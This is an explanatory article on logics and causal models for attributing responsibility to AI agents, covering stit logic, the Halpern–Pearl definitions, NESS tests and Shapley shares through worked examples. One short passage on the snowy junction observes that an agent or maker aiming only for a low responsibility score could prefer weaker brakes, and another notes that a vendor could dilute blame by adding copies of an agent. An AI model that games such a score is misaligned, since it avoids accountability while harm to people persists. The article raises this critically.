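# Symbolic formalisms for assigning responsibility to AI agents

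## What is being assigned, and why write it in logic?

Symbolic formalisms for assigning responsibility are logics and causal models that express the statement "this agent is responsible for that outcome" as a formula with an exact definition, so that a person or a program can check whether it holds in a described case. Logicians and computer scientists have based them on concepts such as causation, the ability to prevent an outcome, knowledge, intention and duty. The agents may be people, but much of the recent work concerns AI agents, which are programs and robots that choose actions for themselves. These formalisms address who or what is responsible for an outcome. Dastani and Yazdanpanah (2022), in *Responsibility of AI Systems*, separate this question from that of how to use AI responsibly, which concerns matters such as privacy and bias.

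"Responsible" has several meanings. Suppose a burst pipe floods a flat. The pipe is responsible in the sense that it caused the flood, though nobody blames it. A plumber who saw the corrosion and left it may be responsible in the sense of deserving blame. The caretaker was responsible for the pipes even before the leak, because looking after them was the caretaker's duty. The landlord may be legally responsible, meaning liable for the damage, perhaps without having done anything wrong. The building's manager may be responsible to the tenants, meaning that the manager has to explain to them what happened. A definition that fits one of these five senses will usually not fit the others.

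The senses of responsibility also differ in whether they concern the past or the future. *A Logic-Based Analysis of Responsibility* (Ramírez Abarca, 2023) gives an example of each. A judge in a murder trial looks backward to establish who did the killing, while a student with an essay to hand in has a forward-looking responsibility, a duty to bring something about. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy links backward-looking responsibility to praise, blame and punishment, and forward-looking responsibility to a person's duties, such as a parent's duty to care for a child. The two are connected because neglecting a duty is a ground for blame when harm follows.

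Attribution assigns responsibility after an outcome, but a machine might also anticipate its responsibility beforehand. A self-driving car, for example, might work out before it brakes how much of a possible crash it would have to answer for. Anticipation applies a backward-looking definition to events that have not happened yet, and it is different from having a duty. The literature does not always keep anticipation and duty apart. *Responsibility Research for Trustworthy Autonomous Systems* (Yazdanpanah, Gerding and colleagues, 2021) uses "prospective responsibility" for the study of how agents "can or ought to" affect what may happen, which covers both.

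For backward-looking responsibility, several of the logics use three categories that go back to the logician Jan Broersen. An agent is causally responsible for an outcome if it brought the outcome about, informationally responsible if it did so knowingly, and motivationally responsible if it did so knowingly and on purpose. The background is criminal law, where an act is usually unlawful only if the person had a guilty mind. American law distinguishes acting knowingly from recklessness and from strict liability, which requires no guilty mind. Broersen (2009), in *Deontic Epistemic stit Logic Distinguishing Modes of 'Mens Rea'*, set out to write several of these grades of culpability as formulas. None of the three categories is enough for blame, because for Ramírez Abarca blame and praise also depend on what the agent ought to have done under some body of moral or legal rules.

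### A model, a formula and a rule

*Logics of Responsibility* (Ramírez Abarca, 2023) defines a logic as a language together with a class of models. The language is a set of formulas with a strict grammar. The models are mathematical structures that represent situations, and fixed rules determine when a formula is true in a model. Here, "symbolic" describes formalisms defined in this way, as opposed to learned models, such as language models, whose judgements come from training on data and not from written definitions.

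A small case shows the parts at work. A controller P can start a pump or leave it idle, and the mains power can hold or fail. That gives four courses of events, and the tank fills in only one of them, where P starts the pump and the power holds. The four courses of events, together with a note of which of them belong to which choice of P's, make up the model. The formula is

[P] full

which reads "P sees to it that the tank is full". The square brackets are the basic operator of stit logic, a logic of action that takes its name from the initials of "seeing to it that". The rule runs as follows: [P] full is true in a course of events exactly when the tank is full in every course of events that P's choice leaves open.

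Suppose that P started the pump, the power held and the tank filled. Starting the pump also left open the course of events in which the power fails and the tank stays empty. So [P] full is false, even though P helped to fill the tank. Had P left the pump idle, [P] not-full would be true, because the tank would stay empty whatever the power did. Anyone who thinks that P did fill the tank disagrees with the rule, and can identify the word "every" as the source of the disagreement.

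Causal models have the same parts in a different form. The model is a set of variables with equations for how each depends on the others. A formula is a claim about the variables, and the rule for deciding whether it is true involves setting some variable to a different value and working out what values the others would have had.

### The case for formalising

Proponents most often say they use logic because it is exact. Ramírez Abarca imagines a judge in a Texas capital trial: a driver has killed a traffic officer at a school crossing, and a loose reading of "responsible" could lead to the defendant's execution. Two of the logicians' own definitions also illustrate the need for exactness. *A Stit Logic of Responsibility* (Ramírez Abarca and Broersen, 2022) writes the active form of motivational responsibility as "the agent intended to see to it that the outcome occurred", and allows for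 an agent who meets this condition without being aware of having brought the outcome about. The definition in Ramírez Abarca's thesis a year later adds that the agent must have acted knowingly. A poisoner who stirs in a powder, hoping but not knowing that it is lethal, is therefore motivationally responsible for the death under the earlier formula but not under the later definition. A reader could easily miss this change in ordinary prose.

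A formal verdict also comes with its working, so that people can dispute it step by step. Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, describe two self-driving cars that approach a snowy junction. If both stop, they avoid a crash; if neither brakes, they collide. On the ice, braking fails with probability 0.2 for the first car and 0.6 for the second. Suppose that neither brakes. To divide the responsibility, Mu and Najib compare four chances of a crash:

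- 1 if neither car brakes
- 0.6 if only the second car brakes
- 0.2 if only the first car brakes
- 0.12 if both brake (0.2 times 0.6)

The first car's failure to brake therefore adds 0.48 to the chance of a crash if the second car brakes, and 0.8 if it does not. The first car's share is the average of the two, 0.64. For the second car, the figures are 0.08 and 0.4, so its share is 0.24. This averaging is the Shapley value, a standard rule in game theory for dividing a joint result among those who produced it. The first car's share is larger because it had the better chance of stopping and did not brake. Its manufacturer might contest the figure of 0.2, the averaging, or the idea that good brakes should count against a car, and everyone can see how each change would affect the result.

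Proponents hope to use such definitions to locate the fault after an incident. Following a crash among autonomous vehicles, human drivers and pedestrians, Yazdanpanah and colleagues would have a program work out which of them caused it and which of them, alone or together, could have avoided it. The most ambitious such plan was REINS (2014), short for Responsible Intelligent Systems, a project that Broersen led at Utrecht University. Its checker was to take a model of the intelligent system, a model of its environment and a model of the rules in force, such as a body of law, and return answers about responsibility, liability and risk. The project produced several logics, but according to the *Final Report Summary* on CORDIS, the European Union's research portal, "the programming part had to be left to future work". The summary also notes that tracing a bad outcome back to a system's designers,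 through the mechanisms that form the system's intentions, presupposes that the AI was programmed symbolically.

That last condition matters a good deal now that most prominent AI agents run on neural networks. These agents can still be subjects of the analysis, because a variable can record whether a language model placed an order without anyone knowing how the network works inside. It is much harder to write down what the model "knew" or "intended". Dastani and Yazdanpanah expect courts to decide real cases, with automated tools in support.

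The remaining argument is that AI systems could use a responsibility model themselves. Dastani and Yazdanpanah suggest building one into the system so that it can find out before acting whether it would have to account for the result. Yazdanpanah and colleagues describe "responsibility-aware" agents, which weigh their possible responsibility alongside factors such as time and energy. Mu and Najib go further and show how to compute stable combinations of choices for agents that trade responsibility against reward, such as cars that balance arriving early against avoiding blame.

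Avoiding responsibility and avoiding harm are different goals. In the snowy junction example, giving the first car brakes as poor as the second's reduces its share of responsibility for not braking from 0.64 to 0.32. An agent or manufacturer that aimed only for a low score would therefore have some reason to prefer being unable to prevent the harm. Designers can counter this by penalising the harm as well.

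### Learning machines and the responsibility gap

Part of the interest in AI agents comes from the worry that they leave nobody responsible. The classic statement of this worry is Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004), which starts from the view that we can justly hold people responsible only for what they control. Control here means knowing the relevant facts, deciding freely and having alternatives to choose from. Ordinary machines fit this view well. An operator who runs a machine by its manual can predict what it will do, and so accepts responsibility for the result. If the machine departs from its specification, the manufacturer is responsible. For example, someone who burns a house down with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, its maker is.

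Responsibility is harder to assign when a machine learns. Matthias imagines a Mars vehicle that stores pictures of the ground it crosses, with an estimate of how hard each stretch was to cross, and later uses these records to steer. If it falls into a hole, the operator gave no command to go there, and the programmer can reply that the algorithm was sound and that the fatal decision rested on experience the vehicle had gathered on Mars. He also describes a lift that adapts to the traffic in its building and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, at considerable cost, which its manufacturer could not have predicted. In such cases nobody has enough control over the machine's action to assume responsibility for it, and Matthias calls this a responsibility gap. Symbolic programs worry him less, because people can inspect and correct their rules. With a neural network,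 on his account, an observer can only infer what it has learned from its behaviour.

The argument concerns only responsibility for the particular act. In a footnote, Matthias allows that the lift's maker might still be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning. REINS started from the opposite conviction, that only human operators and designers can ultimately be responsible for what an autonomous system does, and that the danger is losing track of how. Keeping track has not become easier. *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026) deals with harm that builds up over many steps, where an investigator needs evidence of what each party contributed and what it knew or should have known. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) allows that a chain of responsibility among many AI agents may have no unique end.

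Logic can be used to calculate whether responsibility gaps exist, though it cannot eliminate them. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) defines the gap as the set of cases in which a rule is broken and no agent meets the definition of responsibility.

Even if an AI agent meets the definition, it is not necessarily a moral person. Dastani and Yazdanpanah take three conditions for responsibility from the philosophers Braham and van Hees: the agent is autonomous, acts with intentions and can tell right from wrong; its action has a causal relation to the outcome; and it had a reasonable opportunity to do otherwise. A formalism can test the causal condition and the opportunity to do otherwise against a model of what happened without settling whether the program can tell right from wrong. Mu and Najib say explicitly that they are not formalising moral responsibility. In *Moral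 Responsibility for AI Systems*, however, Beckers offers a definition of it that is meant to apply to AI systems, with a causal condition and a condition on what the agent was aware of. A reader can accept that definition and still agree with Yazdanpanah and colleagues that punishing an artificial agent in order to give it what it deserves is meaningless. A finding of responsibility can still help people decide, for instance, which component to repair or which agent's developer to question.

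### The dose example

A case small enough to work by hand makes the definitions easier to compare. A hospital runs three software agents. A1 and A2 can order medication for a patient, and B checks orders and can block delivery. One day A1 and A2 each order the same wrong dose. The pharmacy delivers a single dose no matter how many agents order it, so one order is enough. B does not block it, and the patient receives the wrong dose and is harmed.

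Four variables describe the case, each of them true or false. A1 is true if the first agent orders the wrong dose, and A2 is true if the second does. B is true if the checker blocks delivery. D is true if the harm occurs. One equation connects them:

D = (A1 or A2) and not B

In logical notation this is D = (A1 ∨ A2) ∧ ¬B. On the day in question A1 and A2 are true and B is false, so D is true. The three agents' choices allow eight combinations. Three of these end in harm, because A1, A2 or both order the wrong dose and B lets it through. In the other five the patient is safe, because B blocks delivery or nobody has ordered the wrong dose.

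The case is deliberately awkward because the patient would still get the dose if only one of the two orders, A1's or A2's, were removed. B ordered nothing but could have stopped the delivery whichever agent ordered it. The equation leaves out whether any of the three knew that the dose was wrong, what A1 and A2 were trying to achieve, how reliable B's block would have been, and whether B had a duty to check this kind of order. It also has no variables for the hospital that installed the agents or the company that built them, so no formula using only these four letters can assign either of them any responsibility. A richer model can include any of these factors and parties, and the answer may change when it does.

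## Did the agent cause the outcome, and to what degree?

Backward-looking responsibility usually starts with causation, since it is hard to justify blaming an agent for harm it did nothing to bring about. The relevant kind of cause is an actual cause, an event that brought about a particular outcome on a particular occasion. "A1's order harmed this patient" identifies an actual cause, whereas "wrong orders harm patients" is a general causal claim. Researchers have precise definitions for general causal claims but no agreed definition of actual cause. *Counterfactual Spaces* (2026) describes two decades of proposals, counterexamples and new proposals, and notes that some researchers now argue for several definitions instead of one.

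### Building a causal model

The equation from the dose example, D = (A1 ∨ A2) ∧ ¬B, is most of a causal model, but it does not specify what determines A1, A2 and B. Modellers therefore divide the variables into two groups. Endogenous variables get their values from equations in the model. Exogenous variables represent whatever the modeller takes as given, such as the patient's notes and the way the hospital configured the three programs. One exogenous variable, U, is enough here, and its value determines A1, A2 and B. A setting of the exogenous variables is called a context, written u. In the context for the day in question, A1 = 1, A2 = 1 and B = 0, where 1 means true and 0 means false.

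The equals sign works like an assignment in a computer program, so the right-hand side determines D but not the reverse. If someone forced D to 1 from outside, for example a nurse who gave the wrong dose from the ward cupboard, A1 would not change.

To work out what would have happened otherwise, the modeller makes an intervention. This means striking out the equation for one variable, putting a fixed value in its place and solving the rest again. The formula

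[A1 ← 0] D = 1

reads "if A1 had not placed its order, the harm would still have occurred". (The square brackets now hold an intervention and have nothing to do with stit logic.) The formula is true in this context, because A2's order remains and B still does nothing. [B ← 1] D = 0 is true as well: had B blocked delivery, the patient would have been safe.

Halpern (2014) argues in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* that defining causes using a model that already contains causal equations is not circular, because the equations express only the effects of interventions. Two people can agree on all of these effects and still disagree about which event caused the harm.

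### Where the simple test fails

Under the but-for test, the most familiar causal test from law, an act is a cause of an outcome if the outcome would not have occurred without the act. B's failure to block meets this condition. Neither A1's order nor A2's does, so under this test neither order caused the wrong dose that harmed the patient.

Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* illustrates the same problem with an election. If a candidate wins 6–5, each of the six winning votes passes the but-for test. If the candidate wins 11–0, no single vote passes, so under this test the victory has no causes.

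An example from the philosopher Ned Hall is harder to handle. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle with perfect aim, and Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it. Without her throw, Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle a moment later, so her throw fails the but-for test too. Philosophers call this late preemption, because one process cuts off another just before it can finish. A definition can treat the eleven voters alike, but here it has to count Suzy's throw as a cause and exclude Billy's, and a definition loose enough to admit hers may easily admit his.

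### The Halpern–Pearl conditions

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl published the most influential repair in 2001. An event is a cause, on their account, if the outcome depends on it under some contingency, that is, with certain other variables held at chosen values. Most of the work goes into restricting the contingencies. Take a model M, a context u, a candidate cause X = x and an outcome φ, and read ⊨ as "makes true". X = x is an actual cause of φ if three conditions hold:

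- AC1: (M, u) ⊨ (X = x) ∧ φ. Both the candidate and the outcome really occurred.
- AC2: the endogenous variables divide into a set Z, which contains X, and a set W of the rest, with values x′ and w such that
  - (a) (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ. With W held at w, changing X removes the outcome.
  - (b) (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x, W ← w, Z′ ← z*] φ for every subset Z′ of Z, where z* stands for real values. With X back at its real value the outcome returns, even if other variables in Z also go back to theirs.
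- AC3: no smaller part of X meets the other conditions. Otherwise dropping a lit cigarette and sneezing would together count as a cause of a fire.

To test whether A1's order is a cause, we put A2 in W and set it to 0. The harm then depends on A1's order, so that order is a cause, and by the same argument so is A2's. B's failure to block is a cause without any contingency. In the 11–0 vote, the contingency is that five of the other voters switch sides.

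The stones need a better model. If the only variables are the two throws and the bottle, with Shatters = SuzyThrows ∨ BillyThrows, the throws play identical roles and both come out as causes. Halpern and Pearl therefore add a variable for each rock's hitting the bottle:

SuzyHits = SuzyThrows

BillyHits = BillyThrows ∧ ¬SuzyHits

Shatters = SuzyHits ∨ BillyHits

Suzy's throw is still a cause, under the contingency that Billy does not throw. If Suzy does not throw, whether the bottle shatters depends on Billy's throw, so AC2(a) holds for Billy. But AC2(b) requires the bottle to shatter even when BillyHits is set back to its actual value of 0, and in that case it does not shatter. No other choice of W satisfies AC2 either, so Billy's throw is not a cause.

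This is the 2001 version, which Chockler and Halpern use. A case from Mark Hopkins and Pearl exposed a fault in it. A prisoner dies if one man loads a gun and a second man shoots it, or if a third man fires a gun of his own:

Death = (Load ∧ Shoot) ∨ ThirdFires

The first man loads, the second does not shoot, and the third fires. Loading the gun did not kill anyone, but if the modeller sets Shoot to 1 and ThirdFires to 0, death depends on the loading, and both parts of AC2 hold. Halpern and Pearl's 2005 version blocks this result by requiring AC2(b) to hold even when the modeller makes only some of the changes in W. If the modeller sets ThirdFires to 0 but leaves Shoot at 0, the prisoner lives despite the loaded gun, so AC2(b) fails.

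Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, went further and let the modeller hold other variables fixed only at their actual values. AC2(b) then holds automatically and is no longer needed. Suzy's throw counts as a cause because, with BillyHits held at 0, removing her throw saves the bottle. The loader does not count as a cause. A drawback is that A1's order is no longer a cause by itself, since holding A2 or B at its actual value does not make the harm depend on A1. Only the two orders together are a cause, and each is "part of a cause". In the 11–0 vote, any six votes together are a cause. Halpern suggests that people often mean such parts when they speak of causes in everyday language.

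The three versions thus differ in the contingencies they permit. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) makes the set of permitted contingencies an explicit parameter of the definition. It also extends the definition beyond equation-based models to models in which "if A1 had not ordered" refers to those possible situations where A1 did not order that are closest to the real one.

### Degree of responsibility

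Every voter on the winning side is a cause of the result in both an 11–0 vote and a 6–5 vote, but each seems to matter less in the 11–0 vote. Chockler and Halpern measure this difference using k, the smallest number of other variables that the modeller must change from their actual values before the outcome depends on X. The degree of responsibility of X = x is 1/(k+1), or 0 if X = x is not a cause.

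| Event | Changes needed (k) | Degree |
|---|---|---|
| One vote in an 11–0 win | 5 | 1/6 |
| One winning vote in a 6–5 win | 0 | 1 |
| Suzy's throw | 1 | 1/2 |
| Billy's throw | not a cause | 0 |
| A1's order, or A2's | 1 | 1/2 |
| B's failure to block | 0 | 1 |

Suzy's degree of responsibility is 1/2 only if the modeller also excludes certain odd settings. In the finer model, the modeller could leave Billy throwing and hold BillyHits at its actual value of 0. Whether the bottle shatters would then depend on Suzy's throw without changing any other variable, so her degree would be 1. This setting is odd because, if Suzy doesn't throw, Billy's perfectly aimed rock misses with nothing in its way. Chockler and Halpern let the modeller exclude such settings.

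The degrees add up to 2 in the dose example and to 11/6 in the landslide, so they are not shares of a total. Mu and Najib use the Shapley value, which does give shares. Suppose the three agents in the dose example settle on their actual conduct one after another. Each agent's share is the fraction of the six possible orders in which its conduct completes the harm. B's conduct does so in four orders, A1's in one and A2's in one, so the shares are 2/3 for B and 1/6 each for A1 and A2. B's share is four times either of theirs, whereas its degree is only twice theirs.

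Halpern calls 1/(k+1) "admittedly a naive definition". It counts the variables that must change and ignores their size. Suppose one voter controls 1,000 votes and may split them, another controls a single vote, and both support the winner. The voter with a single vote has degree 1/2, because one change, splitting the 1,000 votes evenly, would make that vote decisive. Halpern's alternatives include weighting the variables or using 1/2^k, which would reduce each landslide voter's degree from 1/6 to 1/32. He also cites experiments in which people judged responsibility roughly by the number of changes needed to make an act decisive, and later ones in which the number of different ways to make it decisive also mattered.

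None of these numbers depends on what the agent knew. Chockler and Halpern account for the agent's knowledge with a separate degree of blame, which averages the degree of responsibility over the situations the agent thought possible.

### Should the checker come first?

B's degree of responsibility is twice that of either agent that ordered the wrong dose. This makes sense from an engineering perspective, because correcting B's behaviour alone would have protected the patient, whereas correcting A1's alone would not. Chockler and Halpern suggest using the measure to check fault tolerance, since no other component compensates when a component with degree 1 fails.

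The degree of responsibility is much less convincing as a ranking of fault. A1 has degree 1/2 only because A2 made the same mistake. If A2 had ordered nothing, A1 would have degree 1 for the same order, and if a third agent had also placed the order, each agent's degree would drop to 1/3. Adding idle checkers does not lower the degree in this way. If the hospital ran two checkers, either of which could block delivery, and both did nothing, each would have degree 1. A vendor could therefore lower a faulty ordering agent's degree by installing copies of it, while every additional safeguard that failed would have degree 1.

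*Event-Based and Scenario-Based Causality for Computational Ethics* (Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia, 2018) allows that letting something happen can count as causing it. It represents an omission explicitly, as a failure to perform an action that was possible at the time. It also distinguishes causing an automatic event from enabling another agent's choice. For example, someone who tells Pat where Sam is enables Pat's attack, but Pat causes the harm. This distinction applies in the same way whether the chain starts with an act or an omission. If delivery follows automatically from an order that nobody blocks, B's omission causes the delivery just as the two orders do. The account gives no reason to rank B above or below A1 and A2. It uses a separate test for whether the harm would have happened anyway.

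What B was normally expected to do matters more. Halpern describes a patient who stays ill because his doctor forgot to treat him, in a hospital with 100 doctors. Any of the other 99 could have treated him, so in a model with a variable for each doctor, all 100 omissions are causes. A related difficulty led Halpern to combine causal models with a theory of what is normal in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (2008). Suppose an assassin decides not to poison a victim's coffee, and a bodyguard adds an antidote anyway. The victim survives if there is no poison or there is an antidote. The same "or" links the two orders to the harm when B does nothing. A definition based only on the equations makes each order a cause, so it must also make the antidote a cause of survival.

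In the later version that Halpern developed with the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock, the modeller ranks situations by how normal they are and considers only contingencies at least as normal as what actually happened. When a hospital patient goes untreated, it would have been more normal for the assigned doctor to treat the patient but less normal for an unassigned doctor to step in, so only the assigned doctor's omission remains a cause.

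In the dose example, this makes B's score depend on its job. If B was there to check orders of this kind, blocking would have been the normal thing to do, and B keeps its degree of 1. If B checked only for allergies and happened to have the power to block, its omission no longer counts as a cause, and A1 and A2 keep 1/2 each. This result is more acceptable, but most of the improvement comes from ranking situations by normality, and somebody has to supply that ranking. Halpern concedes that a modeller could make any causal claim false by ranking the real situation as more normal than every relevant alternative. He hopes that statistics, legal standards and agreed conventions will limit that freedom.

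### Necessary elements of sufficient sets

The legal scholar Richard Wright proposed the NESS (necessary element of a sufficient set) test. It counts an event as a cause if the event belongs to a set of conditions that actually held and were together enough for the outcome, and the set would not have been enough without it. The test doesn't require anyone to imagine the other agents behaving differently. A1's order and B's failure to block were together enough for the harm, and neither was enough alone, so both are causes. The same reasoning, with A2 in place of A1, makes A2's order a cause. The test counts all three equally and doesn't assign degrees of causation.

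Halpern objects that nobody had defined "enough". Suppose Claire poisons Pamela's tea, Pamela drinks it, and David shoots her dead before the poison works. Drinking poisoned tea seems enough for death, which would make Claire's poisoning a cause. Wright answers that the set of conditions must include Pamela being alive when the poison takes effect. Halpern sees no reason to stop there, since one could also add that she was not immune and that nobody gave her an antidote.

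In *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation*, Beckers (2020) uses causal models to supply the missing definition. A set of conditions is sufficient for an outcome if forcing those conditions guarantees the outcome whatever values all the other variables take. A direct NESS cause is a necessary element of such a set, and a NESS cause is linked to the outcome by a chain of direct NESS causes. In a model with a variable for whether the poison takes effect, the chain from Claire's action breaks at that variable. Suzy's throw is a NESS cause through SuzyHits, but Billy's throw is not a cause.

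The chains create a new problem when Suzy does not throw and Billy's rock breaks the bottle. Her not throwing is a direct cause of her rock not hitting the bottle. Her rock not hitting is a direct cause of Billy's rock hitting an intact bottle, and Billy's hit is a direct cause of the shattering. So Suzy's failure to throw is a NESS cause of the broken bottle, which Beckers rightly finds unacceptable.

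His counterfactual NESS definition adds a comparison of paths. An event is a cause if it leads to the outcome along some path, and some alternative to the event would not have led to the outcome along that path or any part of it. If Suzy doesn't throw, her not throwing leads to the bottle breaking through SuzyHits and BillyHits. Throwing would have broken the bottle through SuzyHits alone, which is part of that path, so her not throwing is no longer a cause. If she throws, the path is SuzyHits alone. Not throwing would have led to the outcome only along the longer path that includes BillyHits, so her throw is still a cause.

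Beckers later adopts this as the causal condition in his definition of moral responsibility, and uses the loader case to argue against Halpern's 2015 version. Suppose the third man fires only if the second does not: ThirdFires = ¬Shoot. As before, the first man loads a gun that nobody shoots. If he had not loaded it and the second man had pulled the trigger, the third would not have fired and the prisoner would have lived. Neither change alone would have saved him. Under Halpern's version, "he loaded and the other did not shoot" is therefore a minimal cause, and loading is part of it. Under both NESS definitions loading is not a cause, because a loaded gun contributes to a sufficient set only if somebody shoots it.

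Halpern's usual answer to such cases is that the model leaves out the mechanism. *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation* (Halpern, 2014) shows that, with an extra variable, even the 2001 version no longer counts the original loader as a cause. Beckers's variant can be handled the same way, by adding a variable for whether the loaded gun goes off, equal to Load ∧ Shoot. With this variable frozen at its actual value of 0, the second man's not shooting is a cause by itself, since if he had pulled the trigger the third man would not have fired. The pair is therefore no longer minimal, and the loader no longer counts as part of a cause. This reply is fair, but it means that the 2015 version gives the right answer only if the modeller thinks to include the right variable, while Beckers's definition gives it in both models.

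He also discusses a case from Rosenberg and Glymour, in which a gang leader shoots a victim and an obedient follower shoots at the same moment because the leader did. The equivalent in the dose example is an A2 that automatically repeats whatever A1 orders. Under the 2015 version, A1's order is a cause by itself, and A2's order is not even part of a cause. Rosenberg and Glymour call the result for the gang "morally intolerable". The result is easier to accept for a program designed to copy than for a person who could have refused, but an investigator would probably still want to list A2 among the things that delivered the wrong order.

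| Candidate cause | Halpern–Pearl 2001 | Halpern 2015 | NESS | Counterfactual NESS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1's order | yes | part of a cause | yes | yes |
| Billy's throw, finer model | no | no | no | no |
| Suzy's not throwing, when Billy's rock hits | no | no | yes | no |
| Loading the gun | yes | no | no | no |
| Loading, when the third man fires only if the second does not | yes | part of a cause | no | no |
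| The follower's shot | yes | no | yes | yes |

Counterfactual NESS does best on these cases, although its author chose several of them. The theories in the columns are more similar than the disputes over them suggest. Halpern's 2008 paper gives conditions under which a NESS-style definition agrees with Halpern and Pearl's, though Beckers denies that the NESS-style definition captures Wright's test. Andreas and Günther have proposed seven definitions in seven papers and sorted them into three competing types, one of which includes NESS. *Difference-Making without Making a Difference* (2026) examines these definitions, and the latest is an instance of all three types.

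### The choice of variables

Billy's degree of responsibility is 1/2 in the naive model of the stones and 0 in the finer one, although the finer model only describes the same events more fully. The same can happen in the dose example. Suppose the pharmacy logged that it filled A1's order first and cancelled A2's as a duplicate. If we add variables for which order the pharmacy filled, A1 is in Suzy's position and A2 is in Billy's. A2's degree then falls from 1/2 to 0, although A2 behaved exactly as A1 did except that it was a few milliseconds slower.

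The extra variables in that example record a fact, but Halpern also considers adding one that reflects only the modeller's interest. If lightning and an arsonist's match start two fires at once, and either alone would burn down the forest, a modeller can add a variable for "match without lightning" and write the equation as "lightning, or match without lightning". The forest burns in the same circumstances as before, but the lightning is now a cause and the match is not, under all three versions of the Halpern–Pearl definition. Halpern considers this a feature because such a model suits someone who wants to know only whether lightning was to blame. In a dispute between the vendors of A1 and A2, either could use the same method to clear its own product.

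Whether an agent counts as a cause also depends on which values the model allows each variable to take. One company dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant into a river and another dumps 60, when 80 are enough to kill the fish. Under the 2001 and 2005 versions, the smaller polluter is not a cause if the larger could only have dumped 100 kilograms or nothing. If the larger could also have dumped 50, the smaller is a cause, because 50 kilograms would have killed the fish only with the smaller polluter's 60 added.

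Halpern defends his account by arguing that causation is always relative to a model, and that people should argue about which model to use. When a drunk 18-year-old dies on a sharp bend, a road engineer and a politician may reasonably build different models, because they can change different things. This approach works well for learning from an accident, but it is less help to a court that has to reach one verdict. Halpern also proves that, as variables are added to a model, the answer to whether something is a cause can alternate between yes and no indefinitely, even if every new variable preserves all the relations among the old ones. An answer that kept changing in this way would be no help to a court. With suitable assumptions about normality, an extra variable can still change a yes to a no, but no later addition can change it back.

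In *Actual causation and the art of modeling* (2011), Halpern and Hitchcock argue that there is a strong reason to accept a model if adding more variables never changes its verdict. They expect an extra variable to matter only when it changes the pattern of paths between causes and effects. BillyHits did this because it created a path from Suzy's throw to whether Billy's rock struck. Adding a variable for the network link that carries A1's order to the pharmacy would not change the verdict, but adding one for how the pharmacy handles duplicate orders could reverse it.

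## Could the agent have prevented the outcome?

Chockler and Halpern's measure gives the checker in the dose example a degree of responsibility of 1, because changing its conduct alone would have prevented the harm. Logicians who study action reach much the same conclusion by working out what each option available to each agent would have guaranteed.

### Branching time and the stit operator

Models of stit logic represent time as a tree in which each moment has a single past and several possible futures. A history is one complete path through the tree. An agent's options at a moment divide the histories that run through that moment into groups, one for each option. By choosing an option, the agent rules out every history outside its group. Chance and the other agents determine which history within the group occurs.

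Two standard conditions apply to these choices. An agent cannot choose now between two histories that separate only later. Agents that choose at the same moment choose independently, so every combination of their options is possible.

Three operators describe such a tree:

- □φ is true if φ holds in every history through the moment.
- ◇φ is true if φ holds in at least one of them.
- [α]φ, the stit operator from the pump example, is true if α's choice leaves open only histories in which φ holds.

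Ramírez Abarca combines them into one formula for active responsibility and one for passive responsibility:

Active: [α]φ ∧ ◇[α]¬φ

Passive: φ ∧ ◇[α]¬φ

An agent is actively responsible for φ if its choice guaranteed φ and another of its options would have guaranteed ¬φ. It is passively responsible if φ occurred, for whatever reason, and it had an option that would have guaranteed ¬φ. Active responsibility therefore implies passive responsibility. These formulas concern only choices and results, but operators for knowledge and intention can be added.

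In the dose example, suppose all three agents choose at the same time. The tree then has one moment and eight histories. A1's order leaves four histories open, and in two of them B blocks delivery, so [A1]D is false. [A2]D is false for the same reason. If B lets orders through, four histories also remain open, but in one of them neither A1 nor A2 places an order, so [B]D is false too, and none of the three agents is actively responsible for the harm.

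An agent is passively responsible if it had an option that would have kept the patient safe in every history that option allowed. A1 had no such option, because A2 could still have ordered the dose and B could still have let it through. B did, since the patient is safe in all four histories in which B blocks. B is therefore the only single agent that is passively responsible.

This verdict depends on the timing. Suppose instead that B decides after the two orders have arrived. B's decision now occurs at a separate moment with only two possible histories. In one, B blocks and the patient is safe, and in the other, B lets the order through and the patient comes to harm. At this moment [B]D is true, and B is actively responsible, although B has behaved the same way in both trees. Ramírez Abarca associates the active form with contributions and the passive form with omissions, but nothing in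 the formulas distinguishes doing something from leaving it undone. An agent is actively responsible if its choice made the outcome certain, and an omission can do that if it comes last.

### Whatever the others did, or given what they did?

Under the stit formula, an agent could have prevented an outcome only if it had an option that would have avoided the outcome whatever everyone else did. *Anticipating Responsibility in Multiagent Planning* (Parker, Grandi and Lorini, 2023) uses a lower standard for agents that follow plans, which are fixed sequences of actions. An agent is passively responsible for an outcome if the outcome occurred and the agent could have avoided it by following a different plan, given the same starting situation and the same actions by all the other agents.

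The two readings agree about that day. A1 could not have changed the outcome, given A2's order and B's inaction, but B could have by blocking the dose. The readings disagree if A2 orders nothing that day, A1 places the only wrong order, B lets it through, and the patient is harmed. Given what the others did, A1 would have prevented the harm by not ordering, so Parker and colleagues count it as passively responsible. The stit formula does not, because A2 might have ordered the dose at the same moment, and A1 could not have ruled this out. This is a poor result for the stit formula, because A1's order was the only reason the patient received the drug, and it is hard to see why A1 should be excused by an order that A2 never placed.

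The lower standard also gives counterintuitive results in some cases. Suppose a goalkeeper facing a penalty dives left and the ball goes right. Given where the ball went, the goalkeeper could have stopped it by diving right, and is therefore passively responsible for the goal under the lower standard. No dive would have stopped every possible shot, so the goalkeeper is not responsible under the stit formula, and most spectators would agree.

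Baier, Funke and Majumdar (2021), in *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation*, keep both readings and give them different names. In their games, which are drawn as trees of moves, a group of players has strategic responsibility for an outcome if, at some point in the play, it had a way to avoid the outcome however the others continued. It has causal responsibility if it could have avoided the outcome with everything else held fixed. They also link foresight to hindsight by proving that a group has the power from the start to prevent an outcome exactly when it would be strategically responsible after every play that ends in that outcome.

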